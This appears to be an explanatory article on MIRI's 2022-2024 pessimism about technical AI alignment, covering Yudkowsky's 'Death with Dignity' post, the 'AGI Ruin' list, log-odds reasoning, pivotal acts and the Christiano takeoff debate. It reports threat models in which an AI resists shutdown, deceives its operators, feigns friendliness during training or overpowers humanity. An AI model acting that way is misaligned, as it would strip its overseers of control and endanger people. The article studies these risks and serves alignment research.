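# MIRI's judgment, 2022 to 2024, that no technical path to AI alignment looked viable

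## What did MIRI conclude, and who was speaking?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American non-profit and one of the oldest organisations working on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend. Between April 2022 and May 2024 its leaders said publicly that they saw no technical approach likely to make smarter-than-human AI safe before somebody built it. They included MIRI's own work in that judgment. MIRI then moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication.

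Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could. They assumed, as MIRI recounts in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky investigated and decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to human survival. In 2013 it took up what it calls agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy line of research, most of which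 it kept private.

Yudkowsky was still at MIRI in 2024, as a senior researcher. Nate Soares, the other main voice in what follows, ran the organisation from 2015, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, would take over as chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI's budget was modest, with annual expenses of $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2023, according to its end-of-year update for 2024.

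### The ideas the argument starts from

The fullest technical statement of the judgment is *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Yudkowsky wrote it for readers who already knew the basics, including how developers train AI systems and what a very capable system would do, and he told anyone who didn't to find a different introduction.

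A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by choosing a loss function, a formula that scores the network's output on each training example, with lower scores for better outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. The developers pick the loss function and the data, but the procedure finds the weights, so nobody writes the finished network's goals into it by hand or can simply read them off afterwards.

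Orthogonality is the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. MIRI's founders started out believing the opposite. Instrumental convergence is the observation that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make steel would both do better with more computers and money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. So each has a reason to gather resources and resist being stopped, even though nobody gave it either aim.

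These two theses explain why a powerful AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, but they don't show that giving it the right goal is hard. Yudkowsky wrote the list to argue that engineers won't manage to do so.

### The statements, 2020 to 2024

In 2017, MIRI began private research into foundations for alignable AI outside gradient descent. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) that this research had "largely failed".

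In November 2021 MIRI posted *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from that September. In the chat, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", which he opened by saying it was obvious that humanity was not going to solve alignment. His colleague Rob Bensinger (2022), in *July 2022 Newsletter*, attributed the silly title to April Fools' Day but described the body of the post as "entirely non-joking".

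The list followed on 5 June 2022, with Yudkowsky's technical reasons.

In January 2024 Bourgon set out a new strategy for MIRI that would probably put policy and communication ahead of research. Bourgon's stated reason was that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

In MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published on 29 May 2024, communications manager Gretta Duleba wrote that the objective was to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide.

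### How little would have counted as success

In the preamble to the list, Yudkowsky said he was not demanding perfect safety, because he expected readers to assume he was. He did not require a mathematical proof that an AI is safe, or certainty of any other kind. He also did not require an AI to share human values exactly or to settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

Yudkowsky said he would accept an AGI that carried out some very large feat of engineering, beyond what humans could do, with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. At one point he set an even lower standard, saying that if anyone at all survives, somebody has solved alignment.

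These are two different thresholds. An AI with a seventy percent chance of killing two billion people and no chance of killing everyone would pass the second and fail the first. Yudkowsky treats them as nearly the same because he thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain extinction. He says anyone who manages that could probably bring the risk of killing everyone below five percent with only slightly more effort. This is a substantial assumption about where the difficulty lies, and he doesn't argue for it in the preamble. It matters less because he claims the field will miss even the lower threshold.

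He sets a low bar for safety, but the AI must be powerful enough to perform what he calls a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A chatbot that answers politely and harms nobody doesn't meet this standard, because it could not perform such an act. Evidence that present-day AI products behave well therefore bears on his claim only if there is a further argument that the good behaviour would carry over to far more capable systems.

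### "Not on course" and "not possible"

Yudkowsky explicitly holds that people could in principle align a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task, although the 2022 posts are easy to read as saying that nobody can. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives no calculation behind the six months. The figure conveys his view that humanity lacks the necessary knowledge, which may look simple once somebody has it.

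He adds an example for readers who know machine learning. Each unit in a neural network applies a fixed function, the activation, to its input. For the first decades of the field, most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Its slope never exceeds 1/4. To correct the early layers of a network, gradient descent carries information about errors back from the output and multiplies it by the activation's slope at every layer. Across ten layers of sigmoids, the slopes alone shrink this signal by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, so the early layers can barely learn. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so units with positive inputs pass the signal back undiminished. ReLU is both simpler and better than the sigmoid, and researchers took decades to discover it, validate it and bring it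 into general use.

Researchers using sigmoids could train a bad network, see it fail and try something else the next day. Yudkowsky worries that whoever builds the first dangerous AGI will be using alignment methods as flawed as sigmoids were, and will get no second attempt. He calls this the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned. He is also confident that alignment has a simple answer. The ReLU story lends some support to the idea that a simple answer can stay hidden for a long time, but it is not evidence that alignment has one.

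He claims these are problems humanity is "not on course to solve in practice in time" on that first try. He expects that ordinary human science would work out which ideas succeed if it had a century and unlimited retries, but he doesn't think either one alone would make the problem comfortable.

How soon alignment must be solved to count as "in time" depends on when AGI arrives. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected that, and the median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. Most answered under ten years, and one answered 52. Someone who agreed with the 52-year estimate could accept much of the list and still doubt the conclusion, because a young field could make a lot of progress in half a century.

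MIRI's stated hopes for the long run make sense only if it thought alignment was possible. Bensinger wrote in July 2022 that MIRI's leadership thought never building AGI would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. Duleba wrote, in a footnote to MIRI's strategy for shutting down development, that MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once it knows how to do so safely. Some of the wording from these years does sound like a claim of impossibility, such as Yudkowsky's remark in the 2021 chat that "we're very much waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all". But that sentence is about a developer who has kept the technology from spreading and has two years to work.

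By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further in one respect. Bourgon reports, again in a footnote, that both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This is a harsher verdict on the present generation of researchers than the 2022 preamble, which said they lacked time and the chance to retry. Soares and Yudkowsky still assumed that the problem has a solution that somebody could find.

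The word "technical" is also ambiguous. An anonymous participant in the 2021 chat asked whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or for social reasons. Yudkowsky said the reasons were mainly technical, because even if a handful of AI projects coordinated perfectly, they could not align a system powerful enough to stop the next group from building its own AGI three months or two years later. The participant objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since all of humanity could in theory agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that this would never happen, and that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

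The objection seems to me a fair one, and the reply concedes its form.

Whether the obstacle counts as technical depends on what one expects governments to agree to, and by January 2024 MIRI had become somewhat more hopeful about what they would agree to.

### Yudkowsky's voice and MIRI's

MIRI had not adopted the strategy that the title of the April 2022 post announces in its name. Bensinger described the post as an account of Yudkowsky's own current models and recommendations. He likewise presented the June list as Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting catastrophe and for thinking that the research community, including MIRI, was not succeeding at preventing it. Yudkowsky wrote both in the first person and called the list a poorly organised set of "individual rants".

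MIRI (2022) included the list with other posts from that year in a collection of "MIRI write-ups", and Bourgon recommended it in 2024 to readers new to the subject. This amounts to endorsing the list as an account of the problem, though not every one of its 43 points.

When MIRI spoke as an organisation, it used more measured language. In December 2020 it reported that its research leadership was "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals it had seen. When Soares reported a loss of hope in the 2017 research, he was speaking of himself and Yudkowsky, and he could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. The January 2024 update, the clearest case of MIRI judging the whole field in its own name, uses the words "very unlikely", whereas Yudkowsky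 had written "obvious" in April 2022. Harlan Stewart, reviving MIRI's newsletter later in 2024, wrote that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about a solution arriving in time. MIRI also continued to fund some alignment research, which suggests that it considered success unlikely rather than impossible.

Refuting several items on the list would weaken Yudkowsky's case, but the 2024 statement could still hold, because it rests on a broader impression that the field has made little progress compared with what the problem requires.

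Not everyone at MIRI held the same view. Bensinger ran a small survey about a year before the April post and found a wide range of opinion among MIRI's researchers. In the comments on the 2024 update, a staff member wrote that Yudkowsky had flatly called alignment extremely difficult but that Soares, to their knowledge, had not, and that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. The update itself included a disagreement with the new priorities from Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme. She thought MIRI had more to offer in the medium to long term through research than through public communication.

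## What did the "death with dignity" post argue?

Yudkowsky opened the post, published on 1 April 2022, with short verdicts on existing alignment work. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it hadn't. He thought the schemes proposed by Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding his own research centre, were far too complicated to work before DeepMind, Google's AI company, destroyed the world. He expected Chris Olah's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, to produce at best a speculative warning that some system might be planning to deceive its operators.

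He then imagined managers asking what to do about the warning, and nobody knowing how to build a system without the problem. The managers would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and rival projects were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic, another leading AI company, held back, he expected Facebook's research lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky argues for almost none of this. He doesn't describe Christiano's schemes or say at which step they would break. The only technical reason he gives, in passing, is that training an AI to look friendly won't make it want to be friendly once its abilities reach far beyond its training. He gave the rest of his reasons in the June list. Most of the April post is about what people should do if they already agree that the chances are tiny.

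### Measuring effort in log odds

People who think humanity is almost certain to die may see no point in working on the problem, since doubling the chance of survival, as Yudkowsky put it, only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. On this view, it is better for managers to hear a warning and go ahead anyway than for nobody to have tried to produce one. He judged MIRI's failure in the same way, arguing that somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was enough, because nobody knew beforehand that alignment would prove too hard.

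He then measured dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that humanity survives. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. At a 0.1% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 999, and doubling them gives 2 to 999, or just under 0.2%. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or about 67%. Both improvements add one bit of dignity, although they differ greatly in percentage points.

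Plotted against the log odds, the chance of survival forms an S-shaped curve, almost flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is on that flat bottom part, where even good work barely moves the chance. Measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds, the same work counts as much as it would anywhere else on the curve, and bits add up. Ten of them would raise a 0.1% chance to slightly over 50%. Yudkowsky told his readers not to count on this. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, a lot of bad news to follow, and then everyone to die.

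Yudkowsky's 0% cannot be literal, because doubling a zero chance leaves it at zero, and its log odds are minus infinity. Bensinger read it as a chance too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress could still leave it below 10%. He also said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's real figure were as low as one in a billion. Yudkowsky gave no other figure in the post, so readers can't tell whether humanity needs five more bits or 25.

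Christiano replied in the comments that he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked measuring progress in log odds. He gave an example in which Yudkowsky put the risk of doom at 99%, he put it at 20%, and researchers then made a very important advance. Yudkowsky's estimate might fall to 98% and his own to 10%. In log odds, these changes are similar, about 1.0 bits for Yudkowsky and 1.2 for Christiano, even though Christiano's estimate has halved and Yudkowsky's has hardly changed. They largely agree on how much the advance helped and disagree about how bad things were to begin with.

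### Why averaging log odds goes wrong

Another commenter objected that anyone who tries to maximise average log odds will sometimes choose the worse gamble. Suppose one plan definitely gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its two possible log odds are −9.96 bits and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30 bits, equivalent to a chance of about 0.32%. The first plan's log odds are −7.64 bits, so someone maximising the average would choose it even though it makes survival less likely.

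The same fault can make ignorance look attractive. Suppose someone facing the uncertain plan can find out, without giving anything up, which of the two chances is the true one. Beforehand, their chance is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. Afterwards, it will be −8.30 bits on average. By this measure they lose 0.8 bits by learning the truth, even though the knowledge does no harm and might help.

Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to gambling. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of bankrupting you has a positive expected return, but it is a bad bet if you expect many more chances to bet, because bankruptcy would rule them out. A sensible gambler stakes a fraction of the money each time, and Yudkowsky thought people should treat humanity's odds similarly while they are low. He thought this applied only if there would be further opportunities to improve the log odds and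 no later opportunities to gain a large amount of probability at once.

The commenter was only partly satisfied, and objected that anyone who expects a run of future gains should already have a higher estimate, because a consistent reasoner's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Yudkowsky replied that in the long term "you play for absolute probabilities". In the short term, log odds are for choosing the next step while the chance of success is still near zero.

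This concedes the objection as far as ultimate goals are concerned, and it fits how Yudkowsky describes his own life in the post. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, partly burned himself out, and now takes some time off. He would have had no reason to work harder then if a bit were worth the same at any odds, but each bit added more probability near 50%. The measure is a good rule of thumb for comparing modest, steady improvements, but it works badly for plans whose outcomes vary widely, which have to be compared using plain probabilities.

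### Why not bet everything on one scheme?

Much of the question-and-answer part deals with a tempting argument for acting as if a clever scheme will work. If the scheme can't work, the argument goes, we are all dead anyway, so only the possible worlds in which it works matter.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the argument is wrong about how people would survive. He thinks survivors would most likely be people who kept an accurate view of a bad situation, and so were ready when unexpected good news arrived. Such news is unlikely to take the form that one person has bet on. The argument also depends on the scheme doing no harm in the worlds where it fails. If the scheme uses up money, talent or trust that another route to survival would have needed, those worlds matter too.

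Yudkowsky adds that people rarely stop at one comforting assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact, reason that they are doomed if it's true, and assume it away as well. If someone makes four independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, the world they are planning for has only a 0.16% chance of being the real one. He says that even if the argument were sound, a person could use it only once, and that people who use it don't keep count.

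Yudkowsky's harshest claim is that in untested domains, a scheme that seems certain to work on first analysis, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none.

He does argue for the direction of this adjustment. AGI is unprecedented, the target is small, strong pressures will work against the designers, and they can't fully test a system before they have to face it. When there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, something the designer overlooked is more likely to break a plan than to rescue it. If an engineer has misunderstood rocketry, the rocket will usually blow up sooner than expected, not fly exactly where it should on half the fuel.

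Yudkowsky gives no argument for the size of the adjustment, which lowers certainty to 50% and 40% to zero. These figures fit together better if the adjustment divides the odds by a constant than if it halves the probability, which would turn 40% into 20%. If "certain" means 99%, dropping to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the odds of a 40% plan by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%, which one could fairly round to zero. If "certain" means 95%, the same method leaves about 3.4%, and few people would ignore a 3.4% chance of saving the world. This reconstruction isn't in the post, and its result depends heavily on the probability that "certain" stands for, which Yudkowsky never states.

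Yudkowsky mentions rocketry and computer security but doesn't cite a record of how often plans that experts in those fields rated at 40% worked the first time. Such a record would have been useful evidence. Rocket engineers can also try again after an explosion, so the comparison supports a discount this severe only if alignment has to work on the first critical try. The discount therefore can't independently support his pessimism, and a reader who rejects his picture of the problem has little reason to accept the figures.

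Yudkowsky applied the rule in his replies to comments. One reader suggested raising the number of exceptionally gifted researchers through cloning or embryo selection, and he replied that it sounded dignified to him. He said he didn't think there would be time for human enhancement more generally, but he favoured starting anyway. Another reader wanted to use mass propaganda to halt the supply of computer chips and set computing back by a few years. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work and what three or six extra years would achieve. He objected that it meant doing something bad and that almost certainly everybody would still die afterwards.

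Yudkowsky thought all of these plans were unlikely to succeed, so he did not rule one out for that reason alone. He was willing to support a plan if its failure would not reduce anyone else's chances.

### Panic, lies and ethics

He applies the same reasoning to how readers should behave. He tells them not to run through the streets wailing, because people would come to associate the belief with those who can't control themselves. He also tells them not to give false comfort, because if good people lie, their words stop carrying information and they can't coordinate with anyone when an opportunity arises.

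He also says that he is "relatively" safe to be around while the world is ending, because he wouldn't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he is sure that no such act would. On its own, this reason depends on a forecast, so it wouldn't apply to someone who came to believe that a particular crime would save the world. His argument about lying is stronger because it holds whether the chance of survival is high or low.

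Yudkowsky knew that blunt talk might drive some readers to do foolish things, but he wrote that he had spent years trying not to panic people and it hadn't particularly helped.

### What was the joke?

The last question in the post is whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and calls the post a preview of what he might need to say if matters really became that desperate. When the imaginary questioner asks which version to believe, Yudkowsky tells them to work out what is true.

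This confused some readers, and one said they would consider the answer a lie if Yudkowsky really did think matters were so desperate. He replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that saying "I'm a teapot" to people who all know better is not a lie. The reader then asked what exactly everybody was supposed to know. The question was reasonable, since a reader could easily have thought the pessimism was feigned.

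Bensinger settled the matter in a comment that he first showed to Yudkowsky and Soares, who both endorsed it. He said that the title and the answer to that last question were the only jokes, and that the rest was no more exaggerated than Yudkowsky's usual writing.

Bensinger also addressed several ways readers might interpret the title. He confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved, or would require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.

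The low estimate also had a precedent. In 2014, before he ran MIRI, Soares reportedly put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. His estimate rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he thought some important people looked cooperative and well informed. It fell again when the political situation worsened and he decided those people were less capable than he had thought.

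### What the MIRI survey measured

Bensinger cited five answers to a survey he had run a year earlier (66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%) to show that not all of MIRI's researchers put the chance of success below 5%. These figures are easy to misread as estimates of the chance of human extinction.

According to Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The five figures are answers to the question of how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Extinction would count, but so would a future in which people survive and lose most of what they might have achieved. A researcher who answered 70% may therefore have thought extinction was much less likely than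 that.

Bensinger's other question is closer to the subject of MIRI's judgment. He asked how likely the same loss was as a result of humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and the same five people answered 26%, 50%, 80%, 96% and 98%. The spread is much wider, but a low answer can reflect pessimism. Bensinger wanted respondents to compare the real future with one in which humanity makes an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years, so somebody who thinks even this would fail should give a low answer. The researcher who answered 26% gave 66% to the question about AI systems, and explained the gap partly by the possibility that AI builders would apply a solution badly and partly by the possibility that alignment has no solution.

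Across all respondents, the median answers were 20% on research and 30% on AI systems, so the MIRI group was clearly gloomier than its peers. Bensinger sent the questions to 17 people at MIRI, and only five respondents named it as their employer, though others may have answered without giving an affiliation. He also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. The answers support his limited point that not everyone at MIRI agreed with Yudkowsky, since three of the five left roughly a one in three chance that AI would not ruin the future in this way, but they can't establish what a typical MIRI researcher believed.

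### "Play to your outs"

Many readers objected to the effect of the post more than to its reasoning. One of the most prominent comments called the slogan "tantamount to giving up", whatever the real odds were. The forum user landfish gave the fullest criticism in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), accepting for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objecting to the name. "Dying with dignity" usually means that a terminally ill patient accepts death and stops fighting it, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

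The proposed replacement comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage. A good player instead identifies the cards that could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as though one of them will turn up. Similarly, landfish wanted people to keep hoping while they looked for alignment strategies that might work, exceptional researchers, or ways to gain time through governance. landfish intended to keep Yudkowsky's strategy and change only the mindset.

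Several commenters thought the change of mindset would alter the strategy after all. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed, which is very close to the mistake Yudkowsky had warned about. One reader doubted that the advice would work for a large group, because a hundred people each pursuing their own out would often interfere with one another. Another pointed out that a card player loses nothing by betting everything on a slim chance, whereas a drastic measure in real life might do great harm for an extra 0.02% chance of survival.

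In reply, landfish said that most violent or reckless plans are bad plans, and that someone with no real way to succeed should look for one instead of settling for the nearest substitute. Any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, so it made sense to work on one of them even if the others looked unlikely. Landfish thought too few people were trying to make good plans, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. A critic answered that damaging plans are much easier to invent than useful ones, so a few misguided readers would be enough to outweigh the benefit.

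Yudkowsky's framing also had defenders. One of them, in *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, listed three ways to keep working when success looks hopeless: change your psychology, change your beliefs or change your goal. Changing your psychology would be best, but people rarely manage it. Changing your beliefs is dangerous because beliefs depend on one another, so someone who talks themselves into hope will make bad predictions about other things. Changing the goal from survival to improving the log odds should do less damage. The defender admitted that it could still lead to the wrong choice in some cases, and the gamble between 0.1% and 1% is one such case.

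Nobody in this exchange measured how the slogan affected people, but it probably motivated some and discouraged others. At least one commenter wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while others found it crushing. The proposed alternative to the slogan starts from the same gloomy premise, so the dispute doesn't change the estimate of humanity's chances. When a commenter pressed landfish about unknown outs, landfish admitted to not knowing of any and claimed only to be working on some things that an out might require.

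## What would a technical solution have had to achieve?

In the first nine points of his list, Yudkowsky works out how powerful an aligned AI would have to be and how much time its builders would have to finish it. Together the points form a single argument that explains why methods that made existing AI systems better behaved impressed him so little. Such a method could work exactly as intended and still leave humanity no safer, because somebody else would go on to build a far more powerful AI.

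### One try at a dangerous level

Yudkowsky begins with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. In about a day, it surpassed everything humans had worked out about the game, without studying any human matches. He thinks people are wrong to expect AGI to stall at human level, as someone might have expected AlphaZero to do for lack of better players to learn from. He also expects a very capable AI to need less evidence than a person does. In theory, one bit of unpredictable information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability, so ten bits could be enough to pick one explanation out of a thousand equally likely ones.

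Go is a favourable case for AI because its rules are exact and a program can quickly play huge numbers of games against itself, whereas chemists and engineers have to test things in the real world. AlphaZero is good evidence that human ability is not an upper limit, but weak evidence about how fast an AI would surpass human scientists.

Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with even a modest connection to the outside world could become powerful enough to kill everyone without depending on human infrastructure.

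Yudkowsky argues that a technical solution would have to work on the "first critical try", the first time developers run an AI that could kill everyone. He accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems, whose failures people survive. But they couldn't learn from a mistake that killed everyone, and nobody can give them a list of what has to be right before they run such an AI.

It is trivially true that some AI will be the first that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's substantial claims are that failure with that AI would be final, and that earlier, safer attempts would prepare people badly for it. His critics mostly dispute how bad the preparation would be.

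### The time limit

Yudkowsky thinks the leading developer can't wait until it is ready. Suitable chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build an AGI. He estimates that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

Suppose someone finds an alignment method that works but makes an AI take five years longer to build. If new projects keep arriving at the same pace, about one every five months, twelve will have joined the leader by the time it finishes. The leader has to hold back for five years, the next project for 4.6, the one after that for 4.2, and so on, for a total of 33.8 project-years. Yudkowsky gives no figure for how likely a project is to stop holding back. If the chance were 1% per project per year, the probability that all thirteen would hold back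 long enough would be 0.99^33.8, or about 71%. At 5% this falls to 18%, and at 10% to 3%.

A method that added only two years would require six project-years of restraint. If restraint had a 5% chance of failing in each project-year, there would be a 74% chance that every project held back for the full delay. The number of project-years grows roughly with the square of the delay, because a longer delay also means that more projects have to wait.

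These calculations optimistically assume that every project is equally careful. Yudkowsky complains that the people leading Facebook's research lab openly scorn talk of AGI safety. If even one capable project refuses to wait at all, the slow method is useless. It could keep almost all its value if something else, such as an international halt, held the other twelve projects back.

He thinks a pact among the leading companies would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. Elsewhere in the list, he puts the deadline, when the next dangerous project arrives, at six months, one year or three years, all too short to allow a five-year delay.

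### Why a safe, weak AI would not be enough

The deadline rules out the easiest way to be safe, building something too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge would do nothing dangerous, but it wouldn't stop Facebook's lab from destroying the world six months later. Whoever has an aligned AGI must therefore use it for a pivotal act while few others have one.

Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying every GPU, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required, because he thinks every act that would work is one that people can't respectably propose. This makes the estimate hard to check, since readers have to judge how capable the AI must be from an example that Yudkowsky would not choose.

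Yudkowsky says people have looked without success for a less drastic way for a weaker AI to stop everyone else, and he sees no reason why one should exist. Humans can't stop every other AI project with the abilities they already have, because the people who would resist are about as capable as they are. The AI must therefore be able to do things its builders could not have worked out for themselves, and he thinks weakness can't be what keeps such an AI safe.

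This reasoning has a gap, because people can fail at a task for lack of labour as well as lack of ability. Ten thousand copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer might do years of security work in a few weeks, even though no single copy could outwit its operators. Yudkowsky could answer that ten thousand fast copies are themselves a powerful system, but he would then need to show that together they are as dangerous as one much cleverer AI, and he doesn't do that here. Governments might also change their minds without help from AI, and MIRI's later campaign for an international halt depends on that possibility.

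He also doesn't think builders could make an AI that can perform the pivotal act and nothing else. He expects the abilities needed for that act to carry over to dangerous uses, just as any method that can drive a red car can drive a blue one. The builders would have to run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on its design to keep it from doing so. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

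### Which premises concern engineering, and which competition?

Some of these premises are about what AI systems can do, and others are about how developers will behave. The argument changes a good deal depending on which premise is false.

| Premise | Concerns | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI will go well past human ability | Engineering | People can still check an AI's work and stop it if necessary |
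| A failure at a dangerous level kills everyone | Engineering | Developers can learn from failures, as other engineers do |
| An AI able to perform a pivotal act can do other dangerous things | Engineering | Builders can make an AI for that one act |
| Rivals soon catch up with the leader | Competition | The leader can take its time, but still gets only one try |
| Some rivals will not hold back | Competition | A slow method becomes usable |
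| No act within a weak AI's power would stop rivals | Both | Developers only have to align a weak AI |

Yudkowsky says that practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. If failures were survivable, alignment would be an ordinary, though perhaps very hard, engineering problem, and projects could learn from each other's mistakes.

The case for a pivotal act depends on the premises about competition. A developer without rivals could settle for a harmless system or spend fifty years on a powerful one, and would have nobody to stop from building a dangerous one. Someone who shared all of Yudkowsky's beliefs about engineering could therefore still reject the pivotal act if they were more hopeful that developers would show restraint.

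### Gradual progress and many defenders

Christiano's disagreement with this picture starts with how AI will improve. He expects progress without sharp jumps, while Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change at around human level, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. The dispute is older than the list. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its account in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist who also expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

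In a passage from *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Christiano expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before "incredibly powerful AI". He associates the former with economic growth of about 50% a year and the latter with 100%, and thinks they are probably years apart. In a 2018 essay he proposed a test based on whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If Christiano is right, nobody will be able to miss the arrival of powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might become able to overpower humanity before it has had much effect on the economy.

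Christiano therefore expects that before the first dangerous AI appears, developers will have run many systems almost as capable and seen them fail in ways that people survived. He also expects companies and governments to be using those systems already. A newly dangerous AI would face many systems nearly as capable as itself, some of them used by people who want to stop it.

In such a world, no single act has to be pivotal. Replying to the list in June 2022, Christiano argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by improving alignment research, showing people convincingly how risky unaligned systems are, and taking the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow quickly. Many developers could each make modest contributions of this kind.

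Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disputed a different part of the argument in conversations that MIRI published in 2021. He thought an AI might become very good at answering scientific questions before it started pursuing goals in the world in dangerous ways. If so, people could get a lot of useful work out of an AI that had no plans of its own, and Yudkowsky would be wrong to think that any AI powerful enough to help would also be able to kill people.

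Developers would still face a first critical try if progress were gradual, but the last safe system would be more like the first dangerous one, so lessons from the safe system would be more likely to apply. Gradual progress could also be fast. Christiano expects the move from "very powerful" to "incredibly powerful" AI to take years, but it could happen in a few months without a sudden jump, which would leave developers little time to use those lessons.

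Yudkowsky replies that the lessons may not carry over to more capable AIs, even if there is time to learn them. Some problems may appear only in those AIs, and others may return after a fix that seemed to work. An AI that could overpower its operators has an option that no weaker AI had. Developers can observe weaker systems in staged versions of that situation, but they can't safely observe the real one. He also has reasons, based on how training works, to expect that good behaviour in the safe cases won't extend to the real one.

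The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both expect useful evidence from weaker systems, and both expect a point after which a mistake would be fatal. They disagree about how much of the problem developers will have seen before that point.

### The break-ins of 2026

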